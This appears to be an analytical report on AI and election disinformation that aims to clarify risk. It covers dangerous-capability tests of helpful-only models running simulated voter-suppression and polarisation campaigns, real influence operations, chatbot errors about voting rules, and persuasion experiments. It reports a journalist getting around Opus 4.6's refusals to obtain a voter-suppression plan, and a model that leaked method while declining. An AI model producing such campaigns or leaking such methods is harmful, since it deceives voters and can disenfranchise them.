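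The models were least convincing on the story about a changed election date, the only one of the three that could have stopped someone from voting. Their average score on it was 44%, only 4 percentage points below the other right-wing story, which was about the politician. The left-wing story about the politician scored 53%. Ten of the 13 models had their lowest score on the election date story, and neither Llama 3 nor Gemini beat the human writers on it.

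Londoners' knowledge of their city may be part of the reason. In the experiments about the politician, the researchers replaced the name, party and constituency with placeholders, which left participants few local facts to check. Repetition probably mattered too, since models whose 15 versions resembled each other scored lower. This link was strongest for the election story (a correlation of −0.65, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). An operator could reduce the repetition by varying the instructions, which the researchers didn't try.

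Real voters would probably be worse than these participants at spotting AI-written text. The participants knew that some of the texts came from AI and were looking for them, and they saw 15 of a model's attempts at each text, whereas a voter may see only one. But the experiments didn't measure whether participants believed the texts. A reader can think a person wrote a tweet and still disagree with it, and a fake election office notice may convince even someone who assumes that a computer drafted it.

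The better a model did, the more often participants mistook human writing for AI (a correlation of −0.92). This is partly due to the study's design, because participants probably expected about half the items to be fake. Still, it suggests that convincing fakes could make people more suspicious of genuine messages, including those from election officials.

### Whether a model can run the campaign itself

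In those experiments, people still did everything except the writing. In *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described its first test of whether models can plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting.

The tested model had tools for operating accounts on simulated social media, where it had to deal with moderation and opponents who pushed back. In one scenario, on voter suppression, a user told it to run a fake grassroots campaign to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In the other, on polarisation, it had to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages. Each scenario had 70 success criteria, and the model's score was the average share it met.

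Anthropic measured ability rather than willingness by testing "helpful-only" versions of the models, which have had less of the training that teaches a model to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview met 59.5% of the criteria for voter suppression and 42.1% for polarisation, according to its system card (the technical report that accompanies a model). Opus 4.6 met 54.4% and 33.7%, and Sonnet 4.6 met 41.8% and 34.0%. According to the April announcement, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 had completed more than half of the tasks. But Opus 4.6 also passed half on voter suppression, so that claim is probably based on the average of the two scenarios, which is 51% for Mythos Preview and 44% for Opus 4.6.

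With their normal training, the models refused nearly everything and scored close to zero.

Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview still needed a person to direct most steps, and that it could not manage a network of personas or coordinate its posts effectively by itself. Outside evaluators' results were consistent with this judgment. A model that meets half of the criteria cannot necessarily run half of a campaign, because even a campaign with excellent posts fails if it loses its accounts in the first week.

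By July, Anthropic had made the test harder. As Anthropic explains in the system card for Opus 5, a model now had to obtain phone numbers and email addresses before it could open accounts, and it had to cope with bans and limits on posting. The operator could also change the campaign's goal halfway through. The scores are medians of eight attempts at the largest size of campaign, out of 32 points, so they aren't comparable with the percentages from April:

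| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

In July, Anthropic still thought that Opus 5 would need "substantial human direction" for many steps of a real campaign. It was less sure about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model sets out two thresholds. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure work of a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive operation from end to end with less than 10% human oversight, and can win people's trust and change their beliefs over time without their noticing. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored about 90% of the available points, which is in the Tier 2 range, but Anthropic called the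 result inconclusive.

Its two reasons were that the model scored at or near the test's maximum and that the model's targets were simulated users played by Claude, not people. The second is a good reason for doubt, since nobody knows whether a tactic that persuades Claude would persuade a real voter. The first is less reassuring, because a score that close to the maximum can't show whether the model has passed the threshold or is safely below it. Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 placed that model between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

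These tests don't measure exactly what an operator who spreads vote-discouraging claims would do. A model could lower enthusiasm for a candidate with true but gloomy posts, without inventing a legal risk or a wrong date. The scenarios are also blatant, which makes them easy to refuse, and an operator could ask for the same work in smaller pieces. In a separate test of Mythos 5.1, a user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with made-up identities. The model kept declining, but in doing so described how someone could compile one.

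The helpful-only scores matter mainly because users of open-weight models can remove the refusals. The scores roughly indicate what an operator could do with an open-weight model of the same ability. Real misuse seems to lag behind the tests. All but one of the cases in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) involved models below the Mythos class.

### Imitating public opinion

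Some researchers worry less about the number of messages than about the impression that many people agree. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that groups of cooperating AI agents could enter online communities, imitate their members and fabricate a consensus. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the argument to Africa, says that older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated slogans, while a swarm could hold long conversations, answer criticism and build credibility over months.

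The argument depends on the messages appearing independent. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 1% chance that immigration officers are at her polling place, and that a report of them is five times as likely if they are there as if they are not. One report raises her estimate to about 5%. Three independent reports raise it to about 56%, because each multiplies the odds by five (1/99 × 5³ ≈ 1.26). If one operator wrote all three, they should raise her estimate no more than one report would, but she has no way of knowing that. This method therefore suits a rumour about officers at the polls better than a false legal rule, because the credibility of a sighting depends on witnesses rather than on one authoritative source.

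AI personas have already taken part in real discussions. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the messages that covert AI agents wrote in a discontinued field experiment, including how they used social identities to gain authority. The analysis describes the agents' tactics but doesn't establish that a group of them can make a view look popular.

Evidence on the effect of a whole swarm of accounts comes from simulations. *IO Factory* (2026) models a campaign in which accounts write in different voices, join at different times and push the same story. It measures how much further the public moves towards the campaign's goal than in a matched simulation without the operators. That comparison is a sensible control, but the public is simulated too.

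A second simulation gives some reason to doubt the argument. On a real platform, a coordinated network usually also posts more, reaches more people and targets them better than a single account, so an observer can't easily tell how much the number of accounts matters. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) isolated this factor by delivering the same number of hostile messages to a population of AI agents from either one source or four. Four sources had no reliable advantage over one. If people react the same way, much of the power of a false consensus may come from repetition. But people may not react like AI agents, and an operator with four accounts would not limit their combined reach to that of one.

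A human experiment with the same design would be much more informative. It would show participants the same number of messages about a polling place, from either one apparent author or several. Until someone runs it, the consensus argument remains a plausible theory about a new ability. Schroeder and colleagues themselves call the impact of swarms "not predetermined". DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can improve both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but likewise considers it an open question whether the campaigns sway public opinion.

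### Matching the message to the reader

A model can also write a different message for each recipient. Studies disagree about whether this makes messages more persuasive. Williams and colleagues summarise one in which Hackenburg and colleagues gave GPT-4 personal data about readers and had it write political messages for them. The messages were persuasive, but not significantly more so than generic ones. *How Far Did They Go?* cites work from 2017 and 2025 in which personalisation did increase persuasion in structured settings. Both findings can be right if the benefit is small, because a small benefit is easy to miss in an experiment.

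These studies are about persuasion in general. For invented legal risks, choosing a threat that applies to the reader, such as debt collection for someone in debt, may matter more than adjusting the wording to their age or politics. The studies didn't test this kind of tailoring, and its effect could be much larger than the effects they measured.

Targeting also depends on data that a model doesn't have. To send a story about debt collectors only to people with debts, an operator needs to know who they are. If one person in 20 on a list is in debt, the operator pays for 20 messages to reach one of them, and can reduce that number with a better list but not with better writing. Burkman and Wohl managed without such data by choosing neighbourhoods and putting three threats into one recording, so that it applied to several kinds of listener.

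### What a million messages cost

Williams and colleagues compared the cost of writing in 2024. A Chinese content company charged about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words, so ten articles a day would cost $4,500 a month. Gemini could write the same amount for 30 cents, and Llama 3 on a rented machine for $9. A smaller model on a computer the operator already owned would cost almost nothing.

Short messages for a million people are a harder case, because each one needs its own text. AI companies charge by the token, the word fragment that models read and write. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave prices of $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. Suppose that each message takes 200 tokens of instructions and details about the recipient, and that the model writes 60 tokens, or about 45 words:

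- Input: 1,000,000 × 200 tokens = 200 million tokens, at $8 per million = $1,600
- Output: 1,000,000 × 60 tokens = 60 million tokens, at $40 per million = $2,400

The total is $4,000, or 0.4 cents per message. An operator would have little reason to pay even that, because Fable 5.2 is meant for very difficult technical work and a much cheaper model can write 45 words. The figure would rise only if the model reasoned at length before writing, which this task hardly requires. An extra 500 output tokens per message would add $20,000.

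For delivery, the robocall case provides a real price. Burkman's $1,000 cheque paid for calls to 85,307 numbers, which is 1.17 cents per number, or about $11,700 for a million. That was the price of recorded calls in 2020, and text messages today may cost more or less, but it is good enough for a rough comparison. Assume also that a hired writer would need one minute per message and earn $15 an hour:

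| How the operator gets the text | Writing | Sending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text for everyone | Almost nothing | $11,700 | $11,700 |
| Tailored texts by hired writers | $250,000 | $11,700 | $261,700 |
| Tailored texts by Fable 5.2 | $4,000 | $11,700 | $15,700 |

A model saves almost nothing for someone who sends everyone the same text, as Burkman and Wohl did, but it makes tailoring affordable. With hired writers, each tailored message would have to work about 22 times as well as a generic one to be worth the money, because the operator could send 22 times as many generic messages for the same amount. With Fable 5.2, it would have to work only about 34% better. With a model at a tenth of the price, 3% would be enough, so even the small benefit that some studies have found could justify tailoring.

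When a model writes the text, delivery costs more than the writing. Doubling the price of the model would add $4,000 to the campaign's cost with Fable 5.2, or $400 with the cheaper model, while doubling the price of delivery would add $11,700.

Posts on social media cost nothing to send, but they need accounts. If an account posts five times a day and lasts 20 days before the platform bans it, a million posts take 10,000 accounts. At an assumed $1 per account for a phone number and an email address, that comes to $10,000, about as much as the calls. The calls would ring on a million phones, though, while a post from a new account with no followers may have no readers. To get an audience, an operator has to build up accounts for months, buy established ones, pay for advertising or persuade real people to share the posts. In *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election*, Stokel-Walker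 (2026) got around the refusals of Opus 4.6, and the model planned a social media operation to discourage voting that would cost millions of dollars, very little of which could have been for generating text.

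## How false claims reach voters

Someone who wants to spread a false claim about voting can phone or text people, post it on social media, publish it as news, or get it into chatbots' answers. AI has appeared in all four routes, but mostly in attacks on candidates and propaganda about foreign affairs. Confirmed cases of AI helping to discourage voting are rare.

"AI" can refer to several kinds of tools. A language model writes text, a voice clone imitates a real person's speech, and other tools generate images and video. The best-documented attempt to discourage voters with AI, a 2024 robocall in New Hampshire, used a voice clone to read a script that a person had written.

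| Route | Case | Content | What AI made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | New Hampshire robocall, January 2024 | Discouraged voting | The voice |
| Advertising | US campaigns, 2025 and 2026 | Attacked candidates | Mainly images and video |
| Social media | Video about James Talarico, October 2026 | Attacked a candidate | Probably the video |
| Planted articles | Iranian operation, disclosed October 2026 | Political propaganda | Articles and invented journalists |
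| Front organisation | Russian operation, disclosed October 2026 | Propaganda against Ukraine, some local politics | Mostly internal reports, some fake documents |
| Chatbot answers | Errors in an audit, June 2026 | Misstated voting rules by mistake | The answers |

### The New Hampshire robocall

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters got a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The voice complained that Republicans wanted Democrats and independents to vote in their primary, and called this "a bunch of malarkey", a favourite expression of Biden's. It told listeners to "save your vote for the November election", claiming that their votes would matter then and not on Tuesday, when voting would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump again.

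The call's advice to save a vote falsely implies that people can't vote in both the primary and the general election. This makes it a false claim about voting procedure, though an implied one. A listener who believed it would think that voting on Tuesday meant giving up their vote in November, which is a much stronger reason to stay home than the effort of going to the polls.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the call. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, but the campaign denied any involvement. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs his preparations from emails, text messages and an interview. On the Friday before the call, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting to send a robocall to around 25,000 numbers on Sunday night. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI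 software. The magician used ElevenLabs' voice generator and sent back two versions 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

Kramer told investigators that he wrote the script himself and included "malarkey" because it gets people's attention. At his request, Voice Broadcasting made the calls appear to come from the phone number of the treasurer of a committee that was asking Democrats to write Biden's name on their ballots. Kramer had found the treasurer, a former chair of the state party, in public filings. He explained that people in New Hampshire are more likely to answer a local number. The company also added a sentence telling listeners to call her number if they wanted no more calls.

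By 7:12 on Sunday evening, Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls. At the rate Burkman and Wohl paid in 2020, those calls would cost about $112, so the whole campaign may have cost less than $300. The voice clone saved Kramer very little money, since Burkman and Wohl had paid their actress only $250, but it let an unknown consultant speak with the authority of the president.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for sending a false caller ID with intent to defraud and cause harm. The rule would also have applied if he had used a human impressionist. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls onto the phone network, agreed to pay $1 million.

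New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 counts of voter suppression, a felony, and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls but told the jury that he had meant them as a warning about the dangers of AI. In June 2025 the jury acquitted him on every count, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

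The League of Women Voters, a nonprofit that encourages people to vote, and three voters who had received the call filed a civil suit against Kramer and the phone companies in March 2024. Kramer never responded, so the court treated the factual allegations against him as true. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) upheld all four claims, under the Voting Rights Act, federal telephone law and two state election laws. It recommended $7,500 for each voter, which is the sum of $500 under the telephone law and $2,000 under the state laws, tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly. His acquittal didn't prevent this, because the civil claims rested on different statutes and only had to be shown to be more likely true than not.

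The League of Women Voters announced that the court then entered judgment against Kramer and permanently barred him from similar robocalls. According to the League's summary of the case, Voice Broadcasting and its sister company, Life Corporation, had already settled and agreed to a plan for preventing such calls.

All three voters had realised that the caller wasn't Biden, and all three voted. The court could still rule for them because the Voting Rights Act forbids even unsuccessful attempts to intimidate or coerce voters. The case therefore establishes that Kramer tried to keep people from voting, but not that he succeeded. The League also had to spend time and money telling voters that the message was false, as did the coalition that responded to Burkman and Wohl's call.

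Text messages would make more use of a language model than this call did, because they consist entirely of text and have no voice that could reveal that they are fake. Aspen Digital describes false texts about six-hour queues, but as a hypothetical scenario for election officials to prepare for. No text-message case is as well documented as Kramer's call.

### Advertising and social media

AI became common in American political advertising in 2026. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign adverts, had identified 220 AI-generated ones worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 worth in the 2024 election cycle. It considers its count "almost certainly" too low because AI is hard to detect. These figures come from *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an article by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The article opens with the much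 broader claim that AI-driven disinformation was flooding voters' feeds. Its examples are all attacks on politicians, such as an advert showing a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton.

Other reporting fits this pattern. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026), campaigns were using AI almost exclusively to attack their opponents. Its main example is an advert in which a fake James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, sings a parody in a dress. Tuquero (2026), in *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims*, describes adverts from a conservative group that distorted his words and positions. Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) reports that during the 2025 New York mayoral race, Andrew Cuomo's campaign briefly posted an AI-made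 advert that used racist stereotypes against Zohran Mamdani.

Adverts like these might make some people too disgusted to vote, but they contain no false claims about voting. Trackers would seldom find such claims in adverts, because campaigns and political groups generally have to put their names on what they pay for. An advert with the wrong election date would be strong evidence against its sponsor. Anyone who wanted to spread the wrong date would do better with anonymous accounts, which advertising trackers don't cover.

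The main problem with anonymous accounts is that few people see their posts. In 2024, when OpenAI first reported on influence operations that used its models, the operators were already using AI to write replies to their own posts to make the posts look popular. Few real people joined in, according to The Decoder. OpenAI rated none of the operations above Category 2 on a six-level scale of impact.

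Platforms can delete posts, but AI makes it easier to keep replacing them. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer turned whistleblower, said in Xinhua's report that an operator can alter each post slightly until some get past the moderators.

### Fake news sites and planted articles

An operator without an audience can use the name of an organisation that people already trust, for example by building a website that looks like a newspaper's or an election office's. The security company Check Point counted about 1,300 new web addresses containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote" in January 2026, as reported in PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026). These figures don't measure how many sites are fake, because candidates, charities and local newspapers also register such addresses before an election.

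In *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, found that Russian operations' impersonation of trusted media brands to target the West had risen by 850% in a year. This increase doesn't establish how many people saw the fakes or whether any of the fakes discouraged voting.

Getting a false story into a real news outlet can work better than imitating one. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described an Iranian campaign and a Russian campaign that had both tried to place stories in real outlets. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared efforts within the campaigns and found that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

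The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to invent seven Western journalists and write articles under their names. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that nearly 100 articles appeared, and that the number rose after war broke out between the United States and Iran in 2026. The articles ran in small to medium-sized outlets. Ahmed reports that Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the articles seemed authentic enough for "legitimate outlets" to publish. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) puts the number of outlets at about a dozen and adds that the operators' AI-written comments on social media drew little attention.

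The Russian campaign had a wider reach but used AI less for its public material. Its operators ran a supposed research platform, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They hired local people who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. These employees did real research, and Antoniuk reports that they, rather than AI, produced much of what the centre published. The campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, but some of it was about domestic politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia.

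Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated this campaign Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. The operators had also used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. But they mostly used it to write progress reports for an unknown superior, in which they claimed successes such as a response from a member of the European Parliament. They had a reason to exaggerate to a superior, so OpenAI's rating is better evidence of reach. But that rating covers the whole campaign, most of which would have been possible without a language model.

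Neither campaign is known to have discouraged voting, and neither is a pro-Russian one that OpenAI had stopped in August. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how the pro-Russian campaign's operators attacked Western countries and promoted a think tank that attached real researchers' names to work that wasn't theirs.

Planted articles are also a poor way to spread most claims that discourage voting. An editor can check an election date with one phone call, and a small foreign website has few readers in any one American town. Planted articles might work better for accusations of fraud, which are harder to check and interest people across the country.

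### Chatbots' mistakes about voting

Voters can also get false information when they ask AI about an election. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already got election details from an AI summary in a search engine. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source, but people can copy a wrong deadline from a summary even if they don't trust it much.

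A wrong deadline in a chatbot's answer is misinformation but not disinformation, because nobody meant to deceive the voter. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) measured how often this happens. In June 2026, its researchers asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, and collected 2,400 responses. For each state, 15 of the questions were ordinary ones on topics such as registration, identification and voting by mail, and the other five contained a false or misleading claim.

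On the ordinary questions, 12% of the English answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 16% were correct but left out something important. In Spanish, 18% were outdated or inaccurate. The share of complete and accurate answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, mostly because the Spanish answers more often omitted deadlines, exceptions or alternatives. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% in English and 82% in Spanish, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61% and 38%.

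Some of the mistakes matched false claims that people have spread on purpose. Muse Spark twice gave the date of the midterms as 4 November, one day late, the same error that robocalls in Texas spread about the 2020 primary. Several models listed only registered Minnesota voters and notaries as valid witnesses for absentee voters in Minnesota, although the state has accepted any adult US citizen since 2024. A student whose only available witness was a roommate from Wisconsin might have given up on voting absentee.

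Five of the six models gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters to fix a mismatch between the signature on their mail ballot and the one on record. Their answers used five business days after the election, but for 2026 the law allowed five calendar days. The deadline was therefore Sunday 8 November, not Tuesday 10 November, and anyone who relied on the chatbot and waited until Monday would have lost their vote.

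Other mistakes were too reassuring. Models repeatedly suggested that anyone could return another person's ballot, which is a crime in some circumstances in some states. Someone who believed them could break the law by returning a ballot for a neighbour.

If 100,000 voters each asked one such question in English, a 12% error rate would mean 12,000 outdated or inaccurate answers, more than the number of calls Kramer paid for. But not every mistake would lead to a lost vote, and some voters would check the answer elsewhere. ISD also chose its states partly because their rules had changed recently or were in dispute, so the national error rate is probably lower. ISD asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces rather than the apps that voters use.

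A test by the States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit, had more encouraging results. It collected nearly 1,000 answers to basic election questions from ChatGPT and the AI in Google Search. According to CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained factual errors in 2025, but none did in a follow-up in three states in 2026. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap between these results and ISD's. The States United questions included how to register and who was running, while many of ISD's depended on exceptions and recent changes in the law.

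Even the answers without errors were often incomplete. ChatGPT left names out of 88.9% of its lists of candidates in primaries for governor. Fewer than 40% of the answers in the study linked to a state election website, where voters could have found the missing information.

The models did much better when a question contained a false claim, as in the Brennan Center's tests. They refuted it in 91% of the English responses and 89% of the Spanish ones.

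The chatbots ISD tested responded less firmly to questions about general worries, such as the security of voting machines, than to questions about specific past accusations. When ISD asked about "ballot harvesting" (the collection of other people's ballots) in North Carolina, only Grok refuted the misleading claim. ISD warns that its results may not apply to new or very local claims.

### The fake video about James Talarico

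An incident two weeks before the midterms showed how quickly a new claim can get into chatbots' answers. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a supposed former student of James Talarico accused him of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account. On 21 October, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported that the man whose name the speaker used had denied being the person in the video.

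Researchers, including the social network analysis company Graphika, linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers. The group had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, in the previous election cycle. The video was probably AI-generated, but it attacked a candidate and didn't discourage people from voting.

The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did AI Overview, the summary at the top of Google's search results, which cited pages that didn't mention the accusation. A reader who saw the citations but didn't open them would have had good reason to think news organisations had confirmed the story.

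The Council's article attributes this to a data void, a subject on which reliable information doesn't exist yet. A chatbot that searches the web for a new accusation may find only the accusation. Google and Microsoft had announced election safeguards the month before, but a safeguard that depends on finding a correction can't work until someone has published one.

Chatbots do better once corrections exist. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports on a test in which NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. One question was based on the false premise that Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv. Russia had shelled the monastery in June, and every chatbot caught the mistake. Reporters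 had been writing about the shelling for weeks by the time the results came out in August.

Nobody has shown that Storm-1516 was trying to reach chatbots. It may have made the video for people on X and benefited from the chatbots by chance. But Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told CyberScoop that information operations now structure their material to rank higher in AI answers. Legitimate campaigns also try to influence AI answers. Run for Something, a left-wing group, has a platform that tracks AI models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to influence them.

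This method would work well for false claims about local voting rules. Thousands of pages discuss whether voting machines are secure, but perhaps only one gives the opening hours of a particular polling place. If that page is out of date, an operator needs only one convincing fake to compete with it. ISD found no sign of successful manipulation in the sources that the tested models cited, and 60% of the citations for ordinary questions were to government websites. Deliberate planting of false voting rules therefore remains a plausible risk, while honest mistakes are a documented problem.

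### Why so few cases have come to light

*Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) lists automated voter suppression among the AI abuses that have already occurred in elections. It cites the New Hampshire robocall, in which AI supplied only the voice. Its other two examples are Russian attempts to interfere in the US election and a campaign to manipulate Americans who supported Ukraine. None of the three is a clear case of a language model writing false claims to keep people from voting.

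The 2026 midterms haven't yet changed this picture, though it is early to judge. Bode and Groome (2026) wrote *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* 16 days after the vote, but it covers a meeting of researchers held shortly before the vote. They consider the technology's reliability and effectiveness unresolved and stress that election officials need more resources and better coordination with AI companies. Their article isn't a count of what happened, which takes time to produce. Investigators needed years to piece together Russia's 2016 campaign.

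A lack of confirmed cases is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because to confirm one, somebody has to notice the message, establish that it is false and establish that AI made it. The New Hampshire call was unusually easy to confirm. It imitated President Biden's voice, and the White House said the next day that it was fake. Its caller ID showed the number of an experienced politician, who had complained to the state's attorney general by 9:11 on Monday morning. The security company Pindrop could analyse the recording and identify the software that had produced the voice.

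If a few hundred people get a text saying that their polling place has moved, some will ignore it, some will go to the wrong place, and perhaps one will tell the election office. Even then, it is usually impossible to tell from 40 words whether a person or a model wrote them. Written messages are therefore probably underrepresented among the confirmed cases, compared with cloned voices and fake videos.

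AI companies can see some activity that outsiders miss, but each sees only what happens on its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. No company sees what an operator does with a downloaded open-weight model.

If ten small campaigns used language models to write false text messages about voting, and each had a 5% chance of discovery, the chance that all ten went unnoticed would be about 60% (0.95¹⁰). A lack of reports is better evidence against large campaigns, because each extra recipient might complain. A campaign that sent the wrong election date to a million phones would almost certainly have made the news.

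## What experiments show about persuasion by language models

A voter who receives a false claim may ignore it, or believe it and vote anyway. Researchers have run large experiments on whether language models can change people's minds and, more recently, their behavior. Nearly all of these experiments used ordinary political arguments rather than false claims about voting, so the results apply only partly to campaigns that discourage voting.

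### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers randomly assign each participant to a treatment group or a control group. Suppose 1,000 people in the treatment group talk to a model that argues for a higher minimum wage, and 1,000 in the control group talk to it about recycling. Afterwards, 58% of the treatment group and 50% of the control group support the higher wage, so the estimated effect is 8 percentage points (pp). Because assignment was random, the groups should be alike in other ways, and the argument is the likely cause of the difference. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 12 pp. Researchers therefore need many thousands of participants to compare several models.

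Many studies ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and report the average change. A rise of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8 points or that one person in ten moved by 80, so it doesn't mean that 8% of people changed sides.

Experiments can also measure an action, such as a signature or a donation. This matters a lot because someone who spreads vote-discouraging claims can succeed by keeping voters at home without changing their opinions.

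### Conversations and single messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from British adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. They instructed 19 models to argue for positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average.

Some participants read a single 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41%) more than its message did, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points (52%) more. This works out to about 7 points for a message and a little over 10 for a conversation.

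The figure for messages is more relevant to most of the known campaigns, because neither Burkman and Wohl's recording nor the fake Biden call could answer questions. Even 7 points is probably too high an estimate for these campaigns. The study's participants had agreed to take part and were given a full page of argument, while many people hang up on a robocall within seconds.

The researchers also found a way to make a small model more persuasive. At each turn, Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that can run on a laptop, wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 to 9 points, roughly the same as that of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator would find this hard to copy because the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's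 service on more than 56,000 earlier conversations.

### Candidates, advertisements and expert persuaders

People seem to change their choice of candidate less readily than their views on a policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in December 2025 in which chatbots argued for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment had more than 2,300 participants and took place two months before the 2024 election (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026). A chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect might not be the same in a real campaign.

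Whether an effect of a few percentage points is large depends on what campaigns can already achieve without AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuasion about immigration among 5,198 people and found no distinguishable difference, either immediately or five weeks later. Newer models did better in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which tested seven of them on 19,145 people. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video from an earlier study.

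This comparison favours the chatbots, because the videos lasted no more than a minute and the typical conversation had seven turns. Claude models were the most persuasive. Grok, which was the most willing to help with fake evidence in the Brennan Center's tests, was the least persuasive chatbot but still more persuasive than the videos.

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared the persuasiveness of language models and human experts (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers could win £1,000. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

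| Who did the persuading | Average change in opinion, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The models' advantage came mainly from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When limited to human speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters.

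This makes the result less alarming for the kinds of message that have discouraged voting so far, since a text message or a 30-second call has no room for 294 words. In such a short format, a model may persuade no better than a competent human writer, and its main advantage would be the low cost of writing many versions.

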